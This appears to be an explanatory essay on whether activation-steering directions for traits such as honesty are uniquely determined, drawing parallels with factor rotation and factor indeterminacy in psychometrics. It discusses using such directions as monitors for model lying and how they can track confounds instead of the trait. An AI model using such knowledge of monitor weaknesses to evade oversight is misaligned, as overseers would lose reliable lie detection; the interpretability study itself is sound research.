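# Are steering directions for traits such as honesty identifiable or arbitrary?

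## What is a steering direction, and what would make it identifiable?

A steering direction is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the internal state of a running language model to change how it behaves. They usually find one by recording the model's internal state on prompts that bring out a trait, such as honesty, and on prompts that bring out its opposite, then subtracting the second average from the first. If adding the result makes the answers more honest, they tend to call it "the honesty direction". A developer who relies on that name may add the direction to make a model lie less, or monitor it for signs that the model is lying. But if many other directions would change behaviour just as well, success at steering is no reason to trust this one as a monitor. And if the direction tracks something that merely accompanied honesty in the prompts, adding it will change that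 too, and the monitor will flag it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer ℓ is

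h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

After the last layer, the model rescales this running total and multiplies it by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The model then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stream as a communication channel that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. They also noted that the stream has no privileged basis. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to mean anything by itself, and researchers look instead for directions,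 which mix many of the numbers in fixed proportions.

### Contrastive extraction with small numbers

In a toy model, each activation consists of three numbers. A researcher runs each of two statements through the model twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a dishonest one. For each prompt, she records the activation at the last token in one layer.

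| | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Statement 2 | (5, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 3) |
| Mean | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 2) |

The mean difference v = (2, 0, 2) is the steering vector. To use it, she chooses a strength α and replaces the activation h with h + αv. If a new prompt gives h = (3, 2, 1) and α is 0.5, the steered activation is (4, 2, 2), which becomes the input to the later layers. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this method with 50 prompt pairs per trait at a middle layer. In one of its truthfulness pairs, the first prompt is a request for an accurate summary of an event, and the second is a request to make up plausible details about it.

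The vectors (2, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 1) differ only in length, and a larger α makes up for that, so they count as one direction. Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity. They multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0) it is 4 / (2.83 × 2), or about 0.71. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so even a middling value is informative. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for one kind of unwanted response twice, on separate halves of the data. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the random directions used as a control.

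### Where the contrasts come from

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for finding steering directions. *Representation Engineering* (2023) prompted a chat model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world", or a dishonest one, and followed both instructions with the same true statements. It rescaled each difference between paired activations to length 1, flipped the sign of every other one, and took the first principal component, the line along which the results spread out most, instead of averaging the differences. On the toy numbers, this gives (0.75, 0, 0.66), which is close but not identical to the mean difference at length 1, (0.71, 0, 0.71).

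*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question and differing only in the final answer letter, A or B, one of which matches the behaviour. The researchers took activations at that letter, averaged the differences over many questions, tried every layer, and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to itself) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. On the same test, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

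Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, take the contrast from text the model writes itself. A person only has to describe the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *Persona Matters* (2026), the model answers 20 questions under a standing instruction that encourages the trait, then again under one that brings out its opposite. A second model grades the answers, and the researchers keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They then average the activations over each whole answer and subtract one set's average from the other's. Zeng, Emami and Choi applied the method to 53 traits in two open models in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). They could not compute a vector for one trait, "evil", in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any evil answers.

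### Reading, adding and removing

Researchers use a direction v in three ways. A probe computes a score for an activation h by multiplying h and v number by number and adding the products. For h = (3, 2, 1) and v = (2, 0, 2), the score is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation. For example, h + 0.5v is (4, 2, 2), which has a score of 12. Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along v, giving h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and the dot is the same multiply-and-add that the probe uses. Applied to the original h, removal gives (1, 2, −1), which has a score of 0.

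A good probe score is evidence that the direction carries information about the trait. A steering effect is evidence that pushing activations along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and a removal effect is evidence that the behaviour depends on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its direction at all 80 layers of a model. This eliminated most of the unwanted responses, but 9 remained in one run and 5 in the other. As a control, removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour in place.

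Researchers often read and steer with the same vector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, uses the mean difference for both. But the best direction for one task can be useless for the other, as the toy data illustrate. The first number overlaps between the groups (3 and 5 for honest prompts, 1 and 3 for dishonest ones), while the third separates them (2 and 4 against 1 and 1). The Fisher discriminant, a standard formula for the direction that best separates two groups, corrects the mean difference for the spread within each group. For these four activations, leaving out the second number because it never varies, the formula gives (0, 0, 1), which puts all the weight on the third number. If the toy model's output depends only on the first two numbers, steering along this direction has no effect, even though it is the best probe.

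Real models show a milder version of this. *Representation Engineering* tested directions for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is. The direction from logistic regression (an ordinary trained classifier) read utility most accurately but barely changed the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions from a regularised form of the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. They compared steering effects at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text, so that a direction wouldn't score better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a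 related gap. Activations distinguished a model that was merely complying with the user from one that agreed on the facts, yet steering with a vector computed from the two together affected both. This may be a limit of adding vectors to the residual stream, since interventions on smaller components might still separate them.

### Identifiability

Suppose a customer buys one coffee and one pastry every morning, and the receipt shows only the total, 9 euros. The coffee might cost 4 and the pastry 5, or the coffee 3 and the pastry 6. More receipts for the same order would not help. One receipt for two coffees and a pastry would determine both prices, and so would knowing that the two items cost the same.

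Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when unlimited evidence of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value. For example, if someone buys the same coffee and sandwich every day and the receipts show only the total, no number of receipts will identify the price of the coffee. Venkatesh and Kurapath call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, gives the same distribution of outputs on every prompt and at every strength.

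Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has a similar problem. Psychologists explain correlations among test scores by unobserved factors such as verbal ability, but rotated sets of factors can fit the same correlations equally well. Even when psychologists choose one set by convention, they need separate evidence of construct validity, meaning that a score measures the attribute it is named after.

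### What the word "the" asserts

Someone who speaks of "the honesty direction" may mean that the data determine a single estimate, that the model's behaviour determines a single vector, or that the vector represents a single concept. These claims are easy to confuse, but the toy model shows that one can be true when another is false.

Anyone who computes the mean difference from the four activations will get (2, 0, 2). With a real model, a new set of prompts shifts the result somewhat, but a figure like the 0.82 between separate halves suggests that it can be fairly steady. However, the estimate is unique only for a given method, since a principal component computed from the same activations was a slightly different vector.

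Many different steering vectors produce the same behaviour in the toy model. Its output depends only on the first two numbers, so (2, 0, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −2) have identical effects on every prompt at every strength. Steering experiments therefore cannot distinguish them, even though the first and last are at right angles. They do differ as probes. With (2, 0, 2), the honest prompts score 10 and 18 and the dishonest ones 4 and 8, a perfect separation. With (2, 0, −2), the honest prompts score 2 and 2 and the dishonest ones 0 and 4, which is no better than chance. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that whenever some direction has no effect on a model's output, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent, and they give a similar three-dimensional example. Their proof treats the effect of steering as linear, which is a good approximation for small pushes, and it requires directions that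 have no effect on any prompt. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a real model's activation space consists of such directions.

The vector need not stand for a single concept, even if the estimate is stable and no other vector would steer as well. Suppose the toy model adopts a careful, measured tone whenever it plays an honest person, and the first number tracks that tone. The four activations and v would be the same as if it tracked honesty. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows the problem with algebra. Let T be 1 when the trait is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for an accompanying attribute. A pure score is T, and a mixed score is T + 0.5N. The mixed score is 1 or 1.5 when the trait is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent, so both scores rank every positive case above every negative one. Both therefore get a perfect 1 on AUROC, the usual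 measure of such ranking. Editing the text to change only N would change the mixed score but not the pure one.

The honesty direction in *Representation Engineering* (2023) is open to this worry. It distinguished prompts that instructed the model to be honest from prompts that instructed it to be dishonest, with over 90 per cent accuracy on new examples, but a direction that tracked the instruction would do the same. The researchers also tested it on scenarios with a motive to lie and no such instruction, where it responded to lies. However, it also responded to hallucinations and to phrases in which the model was only considering what a lie might achieve.

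In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a steering vector that followed the letter of an answer more than its meaning. They had models classify behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected, always labelled A, B and C in that order, and extracted a vector for moving from one classification to another. Under the original labelling, the vector shifted the margin between the two answers by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. When they reassigned the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the same vector still moved the models towards the old letter, by 3.00, while the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.33, slightly the wrong way. Letter and meaning had coincided in all the extraction data, so neither those data nor a good score under the original labelling could show which one the vector followed. On a different set of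 moral judgements, Social Chemistry 101, the same kind of vector followed the meaning more than the letter.

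## What did psychometrics learn from rotating its factors?

Psychologists have been naming directions in data since 1904, when Charles Spearman explained correlations among measures of school performance by one unobserved quantity, general intelligence or g. Louis Thurstone allowed for several such quantities, called factors. In his first application, in 1934, he found five factors in 1,300 people's ratings on 60 personality adjectives, according to Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness* (2020). But with more than one factor, infinitely many sets of factors fit the same correlations, so psychologists have to choose among them.

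### The common factor model

House fires that attract more fire engines also do more damage because the size of the fire affects both. Among fires of equal size, the correlation should vanish. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, uses this example to explain common factors. A common factor explains correlations among test scores in the same way, but it can't be measured directly.

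In symbols, the model is

x = Λf + e.

Here x is the list of one person's test scores, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and f is the list of that person's factor scores. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. The last term, e, is whatever is specific to each test, including error. In the simplest version, each factor has variance 1, and the factors are uncorrelated with each other and with the specific parts, which are also uncorrelated among themselves. It follows that two tests can correlate only through the factors they share. To get their correlation, one multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds up the products. For all the tests at once, the correlation matrix is

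Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and Ψ holds the specific variances on its diagonal.

Now let T be any rotation matrix, which means that TTᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing Λ with ΛT gives

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ,

so every correlation stays as it was. The factor scores change from f to Tᵀf, and because ΛT times Tᵀf is Λf, each person's predicted test scores also stay the same. The new factors still have variance 1 and are still uncorrelated. Testing more people therefore cannot help, since the rotated solution matches the true correlations as well as the original does.

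An example with four tests shows how rotation affects the interpretation of factors. Vocabulary and reading load 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a numerical one, and arithmetic and algebra do the reverse. The last two columns of the table give the loadings after a 45-degree rotation, which turns each 0.8 into two loadings of size 0.8 × 0.707, or about 0.57.

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General | Numerical tilt |
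|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With the verbal and numerical factors, vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64. With the rotated factors, both products are 0.32, which again add up to 0.64. Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0 with either pair of factors, since the rotated products are 0.32 and −0.32.

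The psychology is quite different, though. In the verbal and numerical columns, there are two unrelated abilities and no general intelligence, whereas in the other two, every test draws on general ability and people also differ in their tilt towards numbers or words. A student who scores 1 on both the verbal and the numerical factor scores 1.41 on general ability and 0 on tilt. Both descriptions of her are correct and predict the same marks.

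The example takes the specific variances (0.36 for each test) as known. As Steiger points out, four tests can never determine them for two factors, and this is a separate problem from rotation. A correlation of 0.64 between vocabulary and reading could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.8, or equally from 0.9 and 0.71. A third verbal test would resolve this ambiguity, because three correlations are enough to determine three loadings, but it would not resolve the rotation.

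### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone chose among rotations by looking for the one with the most zero loadings. Ideally, each test should depend on only a few of the factors, and each pair of factors should have several tests that load on one but not the other. He called this simple structure. To check for it visually, he plotted the tests by their loadings on two factors. The points should form two streaks running out from the origin, with few points in between. He found rotations by hand and never interpreted a result without inspecting these diagrams. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote his surprise that so plausible an idea should meet with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

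In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned the idea into a formula, varimax, which is still the most popular method of rotation. Varimax squares the loadings on each factor, computes the variance of the squares, and chooses the rotation that maximizes the sum of these variances. This pushes loadings towards either zero or a large value. In the example, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 0.10. The numerical factor has the same variance, so the total is 0.20. After the 45-degree rotation, every squared loading is 0.32 and the total is 0, the lowest possible. Varimax therefore returns the verbal and numerical factors.

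If general ability and tilt were the real causes of the scores, the correlations would be the same, and varimax would still return the verbal and numerical factors. Varimax selects factors that are easy to describe, and Steiger complains that its users lost sight of why one would expect to find simple structure at all. The result also depends on which tests people chose to write. A battery with many pure vocabulary and arithmetic tests will produce streaks along the verbal and numerical axes.

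In 1956, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that if the factors are Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve), all rotations fit the data equally well. This seemed to complete the statistical case against rotation. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asked of the factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Textbooks continued to present Anderson and Rubin's result and then, often a few pages later, recommend rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret.

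### Factors that are not Gaussian

Anderson and Rubin's result depends on the factors being Gaussian. James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem implies that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation. If the factors are independent and have some other distribution, the cloud of factor scores has features, such as corners or streaks, that show where the axes are. The rotation is then identifiable, up to the order of the factors and their signs.

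The simplest case is two independent factors that are each +1 or −1, like two coin flips. Plotted against each other, the scores form the four corners of a square. A rotation by 45 degrees puts those corners on the axes. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is 1.41 or −1.41, the other must be 0. Detecting this dependence requires statistics other than correlations. Independent component analysis, a family of methods developed mostly outside psychology, searches for the axes along which the coordinates are as independent as possible.

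Rohe and Zeng show that varimax had always done something similar. They apply it to the scores of individuals as well as to the loadings. For uncorrelated scores with variance 1, varimax maximises the sum, over the factors, of the average fourth power of the scores. For a single factor with mean 0 and variance 1, this average is the kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. The table gives the sum for two independent factors with three different distributions.

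| Distribution of each factor | Kurtosis | Total on the true axes | Total after rotating by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 for nine people in ten, otherwise 3.16 or −3.16 | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With Gaussian factors, the total is the same at every angle, as Anderson and Rubin's result requires. With the mostly-zero factors, the total is higher at the true axes, and varimax finds them. With the coin flips, varimax picks axes that are 45 degrees off, although other methods can identify the true ones. This is why Rohe and Zeng's theorem requires a kurtosis above 3. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) meets this condition, provided its kurtosis is defined. Thurstone noticed that a round cloud of points "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". When he inspected his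 diagrams for streaks and empty space, he was checking, without knowing it, the assumption that makes the rotation identifiable.

Their main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the 102,660 words they contain. Plots of the leading principal components against each other show streaks at odd angles, and varimax rotates the streaks onto the axes. These data suit the method because most articles have nothing to do with most topics. Human abilities suit it less well. People who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others, so independence is doubtful, and publishers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve. Even in large data sets, the method may fail if the factors are only slightly non-Gaussian or if their number grows with the data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han, 2022) gives conditions for success and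 failure in those cases.

Even an identifiable rotation only picks out the axes along which the scores vary independently, if there are any. No rotation can establish whether the axis with high loadings for vocabulary and reading should be called "verbal ability" or "years of schooling".

### Eysenck's axes and Gray's

Hans Eysenck described much of human temperament with two axes, extraversion and neuroticism (roughly, emotional instability). His student Jeffrey Gray kept the same two-dimensional space but rotated the axes. Gray's axes were impulsivity and anxiety, which he interpreted as sensitivity to signals of reward and of punishment, respectively. On this view, extraversion is the balance between the two sensitivities and neuroticism is their combined strength, much as tilt and general ability were the difference and the sum of verbal and numerical ability.

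Sources disagree about the angle between Gray's anxiety axis and the neuroticism axis. Zinbarg and Revelle (1989), in *Personality and Conditioning*, give it as 45 degrees, while Pickering and Corr (2008), in *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, put it at about 30. The magazine The Psychologist describes Gray's anxiety as about two parts neuroticism to one part introversion, which gives an angle of about 27 degrees. Correlations among questionnaire answers cannot show which of these angles is right, or whether the axes should be rotated at all.

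Gray's reasons for preferring his axes came from outside the questionnaires. In animal experiments, drugs that relieve anxiety changed responses to signals of punishment and to the absence of an expected reward, but had little effect on responses to reward itself. If one biological system handles punishment and another handles reward, axes that match the two systems give a simpler account of causes. Pickering and Corr call this "more causally efficient".

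The theories also made different predictions about learning. Eysenck thought that introverts are more easily aroused and therefore learn better from cues for both reward and punishment, as long as arousal stays moderate. Gray agreed about punishment but expected extraverts to learn better from cues for reward. Zinbarg and Revelle tested these and two other theories in four experiments, in which people had to learn when to respond to a cue and when to hold back. Performance was more closely related to impulsivity and anxiety than to extraversion and neuroticism, which favours Gray's axes. But the pattern differed from Gray's prediction. In all four experiments, anxiety impaired learning more in impulsive people than in unimpulsive ones, and in two of them it helped unimpulsive people learn. The results also contradicted both men's hypotheses about extraversion.

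Algebra shows why such an experiment can favour one pair of axes when correlations cannot. If E is extraversion and N is neuroticism, a 45-degree rotation makes impulsivity (N + E)/√2 and anxiety (N − E)/√2. Any weighted sum of impulsivity and anxiety is also a weighted sum of E and N, so both pairs of axes predict such an effect equally well. An interaction, in which the effect of anxiety depends on impulsivity, involves their product, which is (N² − E²)/2. Someone using Eysenck's axes can still describe the interaction, but only as curved effects of N and E with opposite signs. The evidence for Gray's axes is that they make the description simpler. This is a better reason than Thurstone's because it concerns behaviour in experiments that weren't used to fit the factors.

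Biology hasn't settled where the axes belong. *The relationship between Gray's and Eysenck's personality spaces* confirmed that anxiety lies at an angle to neuroticism but found that impulsivity and anxiety may not be at right angles. In 2000 Gray and Neil McNaughton revised the biological theory that had justified the axes, separating fear from anxiety and making anxiety a response to conflicting goals.

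### Is honesty a factor of its own?

Most personality psychologists use the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee proposed a rival model, HEXACO, with a sixth factor called Honesty-Humility, a tendency to be sincere, fair and modest. Three of the other factors are much the same in both models. According to *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity*, HEXACO's Agreeableness and Emotionality are roughly rotated versions of Big Five agreeableness and neuroticism, while Honesty-Humility has no direct counterpart. The traits that define it are peripheral to Big Five agreeableness.

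This dispute is therefore only partly about rotation. Rotating axes within a space never changes the fit, but adding an axis can. Suppose, as an idealised case, that honesty and patience are uncorrelated traits and that a five-factor questionnaire measures only their sum, labelled agreeableness. An honest person who holds grudges and a forgiving person who cheats can then get the same score. Adding an axis for the difference between the traits separates these two people, and a rotation of the sum and difference axes then recovers honesty and patience.

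Supporters of HEXACO point to behaviour that follows such a split. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* describes Honesty-Humility as active cooperation, or not exploiting others when one could, and HEXACO Agreeableness as reactive cooperation, or continuing to cooperate with people despite misgivings about them. The two scales give different results in studies of cheating, crime, workplace delinquency, forgiveness and revenge.

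On the other side, Denissen, Soto and colleagues tried in three studies to add a scale for prosocial and antisocial traits to an established Big Five questionnaire. The new scale had convergent validity, since it agreed well with existing measures of honesty-humility. But it lacked discriminant validity, because they could not separate it well enough from the questionnaire's own agreeableness scale. The result cannot show whether honesty is a part of agreeableness or whether this particular agreeableness scale already contained a good deal of honesty. According to Replication Index's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020), published some two decades after Ashton and Lee's proposal, a special issue of the *European Journal of Personality* did not resolve the matter either.

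### Scores that stay undetermined

A deeper problem is that people's factor scores remain undetermined even if everyone agrees on the number of factors, the rotation and every loading. In the example with four tests, each person has two factor scores and four specific scores, and four test results are not enough to determine these six unknowns, however many people take the tests.

The mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed this out in a 1928 review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*. The argument continued into the 1930s, then faded as methods with several factors became popular. *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (Steiger, 1979) documents how psychologists had much the same argument again in the 1970s.

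Louis Guttman worked out in 1955 how bad it can get. Take a single factor f with variance 1. Let f̂ be the best prediction of f from a weighted sum of the tests, and let R be the correlation between f̂ and f, so that R² is the share of the factor's variance that the tests can predict. Then

f = f̂ + u,

where f̂ has variance R², and the remainder u has variance 1 − R² and is uncorrelated with every test. Now reverse the sign of the remainder to make a rival factor:

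f* = f̂ − u.

This rival also has variance 1. Since u is uncorrelated with the tests, f* has the same correlation with each test as f does, and therefore the same loadings. By every requirement of the model, it is as good a factor as f. The correlation between the two is the variance of f̂ minus the variance of u:

R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1.

No other candidate can have a correlation with f lower than 2R² − 1. Every candidate has the form f̂ + w, where w has the same variance as u, 1 − R². Its correlation with f is R² plus the covariance of u and w, and that covariance cannot be lower than −(1 − R²).

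If R² is 0.8, two factors with identical loadings can correlate as weakly as 0.6. If R² is 0.5, they can be uncorrelated, even though each correlates at 0.71 with the best prediction. Below 0.5, they can be negatively correlated. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) takes an R² of 0.5 as the minimum for acceptable scores and 0.8 or 0.9 as a more reasonable benchmark. Scores can therefore meet the minimum even when two factors with the same loadings are uncorrelated.

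For the verbal factor in the example, which has two tests with loadings of 0.8, R² is 0.78 and the lowest correlation is 0.56. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, gives a case with four tests and loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. There R² is 0.74 and the lowest correlation is 0.48, so one factor predicts only 23 per cent of its rival's variance. Johnson also notes that the remainder u can have almost any distribution, so the same test scores are consistent with an ability that is spread symmetrically through the population and with one that a small group of people have in exceptional amounts.

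Psychometricians have disagreed about what to conclude. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that there is one factor, that people's scores on it are uncertain, and that a probability distribution over those scores is all anyone needs. Michael Maraun replied in 1996 that there are infinitely many common factors, because the model defines a common factor only as a variable that satisfies its equations, and infinitely many variables do. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, leans towards Maraun's view, arguing that describing the uncertainty doesn't remove it, since the best prediction of the factor has too little variance to be the factor itself.

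Adding tests helps. With ten tests that each load 0.8 on the same factor, R² rises to 0.95 and the lowest possible correlation between rival versions of the factor rises to 0.89. Peeters proves that the rivals converge to one as the number of tests goes to infinity, provided that the number of factors stays finite and each factor keeps its share of the new tests. Steiger (1994) places this solution in a "factor analytic never-never land", because somebody has to decide which new tests measure the same factor, and nobody can do that without already knowing what the factor is. Johnson gives the example of a psychologist who adds a test of finding one's way around a town to a set of mental rotation tests. The new factor may be a better estimate of the old ability, or it may be a broader ability, spatial reasoning, and there may be no fact that decides which.

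### How much of this applies to steering directions?

The rotation problem applies most directly when researchers break activations down into directions without using labels. Suppose the rows of a matrix H are activations, and H is approximately ZVᵀ, where the columns of V are directions and Z gives the amount of each direction in each activation. Then (ZT)(VT)ᵀ gives the same approximation for any rotation T, so a further rule has to pick the axes. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, a convention that resembles Thurstone's and has no obvious connection to meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, uses a rule closer to simple structure. Its dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has numbers, so the freedom to choose directions is not strictly a rotation. Its directions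 still need the kind of defence that Rohe and Zeng give for varimax, which is that the true components are sparse and that the right sort of sparsity leaves only one solution.

A contrastive vector does not have this problem in the same form. In the example, students who have had extra language lessons might score 1 point higher on the verbal factor than a control group, which raises their average scores on the four tests by (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). In terms of the rotated factors, the lessons raised general ability by 0.71 and lowered numerical tilt by 0.71, which gives the same effect on the four tests. The difference between the groups fixes the direction, and the choice of factors only affects how one describes it. Similarly, the difference between average activations on honest and dishonest prompts is the same vector whatever axes one uses for the activation space.

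Researchers still have to choose which groups to compare. If the lessons had covered both languages and mathematics, the difference would have been (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which lies along general ability. A researcher could mislabel this the verbal direction without making any error in the arithmetic. The same can happen with honest and dishonest prompts. The choice of estimator also changes the direction, as the toy activations showed. The rotation problem returns if researchers collect vectors for dozens of traits and then look for a few dimensions underlying them, such as a general factor.

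Some things that are undetermined in a factor model are also fixed in a trained network. Factor scores are unobserved, whereas anyone with access to the model can record its activations exactly. A probe score is calculated from those activations, so it is known exactly too, though it may be a score for the wrong attribute. The coordinates are fixed once the weights are frozen. The residual stream can be rotated, as Elhage and colleagues noted, but only if the weights are changed to match, so rotating a steering vector by itself changes the intervention. In the toy model, whose output depends on the first two of three numbers, rotating (2, 0, 0) by 45 degrees towards the second number gives (1.41, 1.41, 0), which will generally have a different effect.

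The closer parallel is with factor indeterminacy. A factor consists of a part that the tests determine and a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them. The steering vector (2, 0, 2) also has an arbitrary part, its third number, and reversing the sign of that number gives (2, 0, −2), which works equally well. Half of the squared length of (2, 0, 2) lies in the part that has an effect, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The same formula gives the same answer for two rival factors with an R² of 0.5. The steering vector is, if anything, less constrained than a factor. A factor must have variance 1, which limits the size of its arbitrary part, but the third number can be any size, so (2, 0, 200) steers the toy model exactly as (2, 0, 2) does.

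## Can many different vectors produce the same behaviour?

In the toy model, the third number has no effect on the output, so a researcher can set it to any value in a steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that real language models have such directions too, and that behaviour alone therefore never identifies a steering vector. Their algebra is correct, but it depends on a condition that neither their proof nor their experiments establish.

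### The null-space argument

Let F be the part of the model after the steered layer. It takes an activation h and returns the logits, the scores for every token in the vocabulary. Steering replaces F(h) with F(h + αv).

The Jacobian J is a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's score changes as that number changes. For a small push,

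F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv.

Now suppose that some vector w, other than zero, satisfies Jw = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv,

so v + w and v have the same effect to first order. The same is true of v + βw for every number β. These vectors also point in different directions. If v + βw were a rescaled copy of v, then v would be a multiple of w and would have no effect at all. So if v has any effect, infinitely many directions share it.

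All this requires a null space that contains more than the zero vector. The dimension of the null space is the number of columns of J minus its rank, where the rank is the number of independent directions that affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath take about 4,000 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens as typical. Because there are more outputs than inputs, the rank can be the full 4,000, which would leave only the zero vector in the null space. They reply that a model's outputs vary in far fewer ways than 50,000 scores would allow, and they count only directions whose effect exceeds some threshold, such as a ten-thousandth of the largest effect. But a direction below the threshold can still have a small effect. If w has a thousandth of the effect of v, adding a little of w makes no visible difference, but adding a thousand times as much does. The toy vector (2,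 0, 200) therefore has no exact counterpart in a model where J has full rank.

Some real models have an exact null direction. In GPT-2, every attention and feed-forward part, and the final scoring step, first subtracts the activation's mean from each of its numbers. Adding the same constant to every number therefore has no effect on the output, on any prompt and at any strength, so no steering vector for GPT-2 is identifiable from behaviour. But this direction accounts for only one of the 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2, and requiring the numbers in v to add up to zero removes the ambiguity. The Llama and Qwen models that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested don't subtract the mean, so they lack this null direction.

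The second part of the proof relies on transforming the activation space and changing the weights to match. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that nobody can do this to a frozen model, so for a deployed model only the null space matters.

### One vector for every prompt

The Jacobian depends on the activation, which depends on the prompt. Equivalent vectors must give the same outputs on every prompt, so w has to be in the null space for all prompts, which is a much stronger condition than being in it for one. Suppose the activation has three components, and the output depends on the first two for one prompt and on the first and third for another. Then (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the first prompt and (0, 1, 0) has no effect on the second, but the only vector in both null spaces is zero.

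Llama models, for example, rescale the last layer's activation to a standard size before the final scoring step. Lengthening that activation without changing its direction therefore leaves the output the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula. This gives every prompt a null direction at the last layer, but that direction is the prompt's own activation, so it differs from one prompt to the next.

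Venkatesh and Kurapath show that extra prompts don't help identify the steering vector if all the Jacobians have the same null space. They illustrate this with prompts that all depend on the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions, but they assume this overlap and do not measure it.

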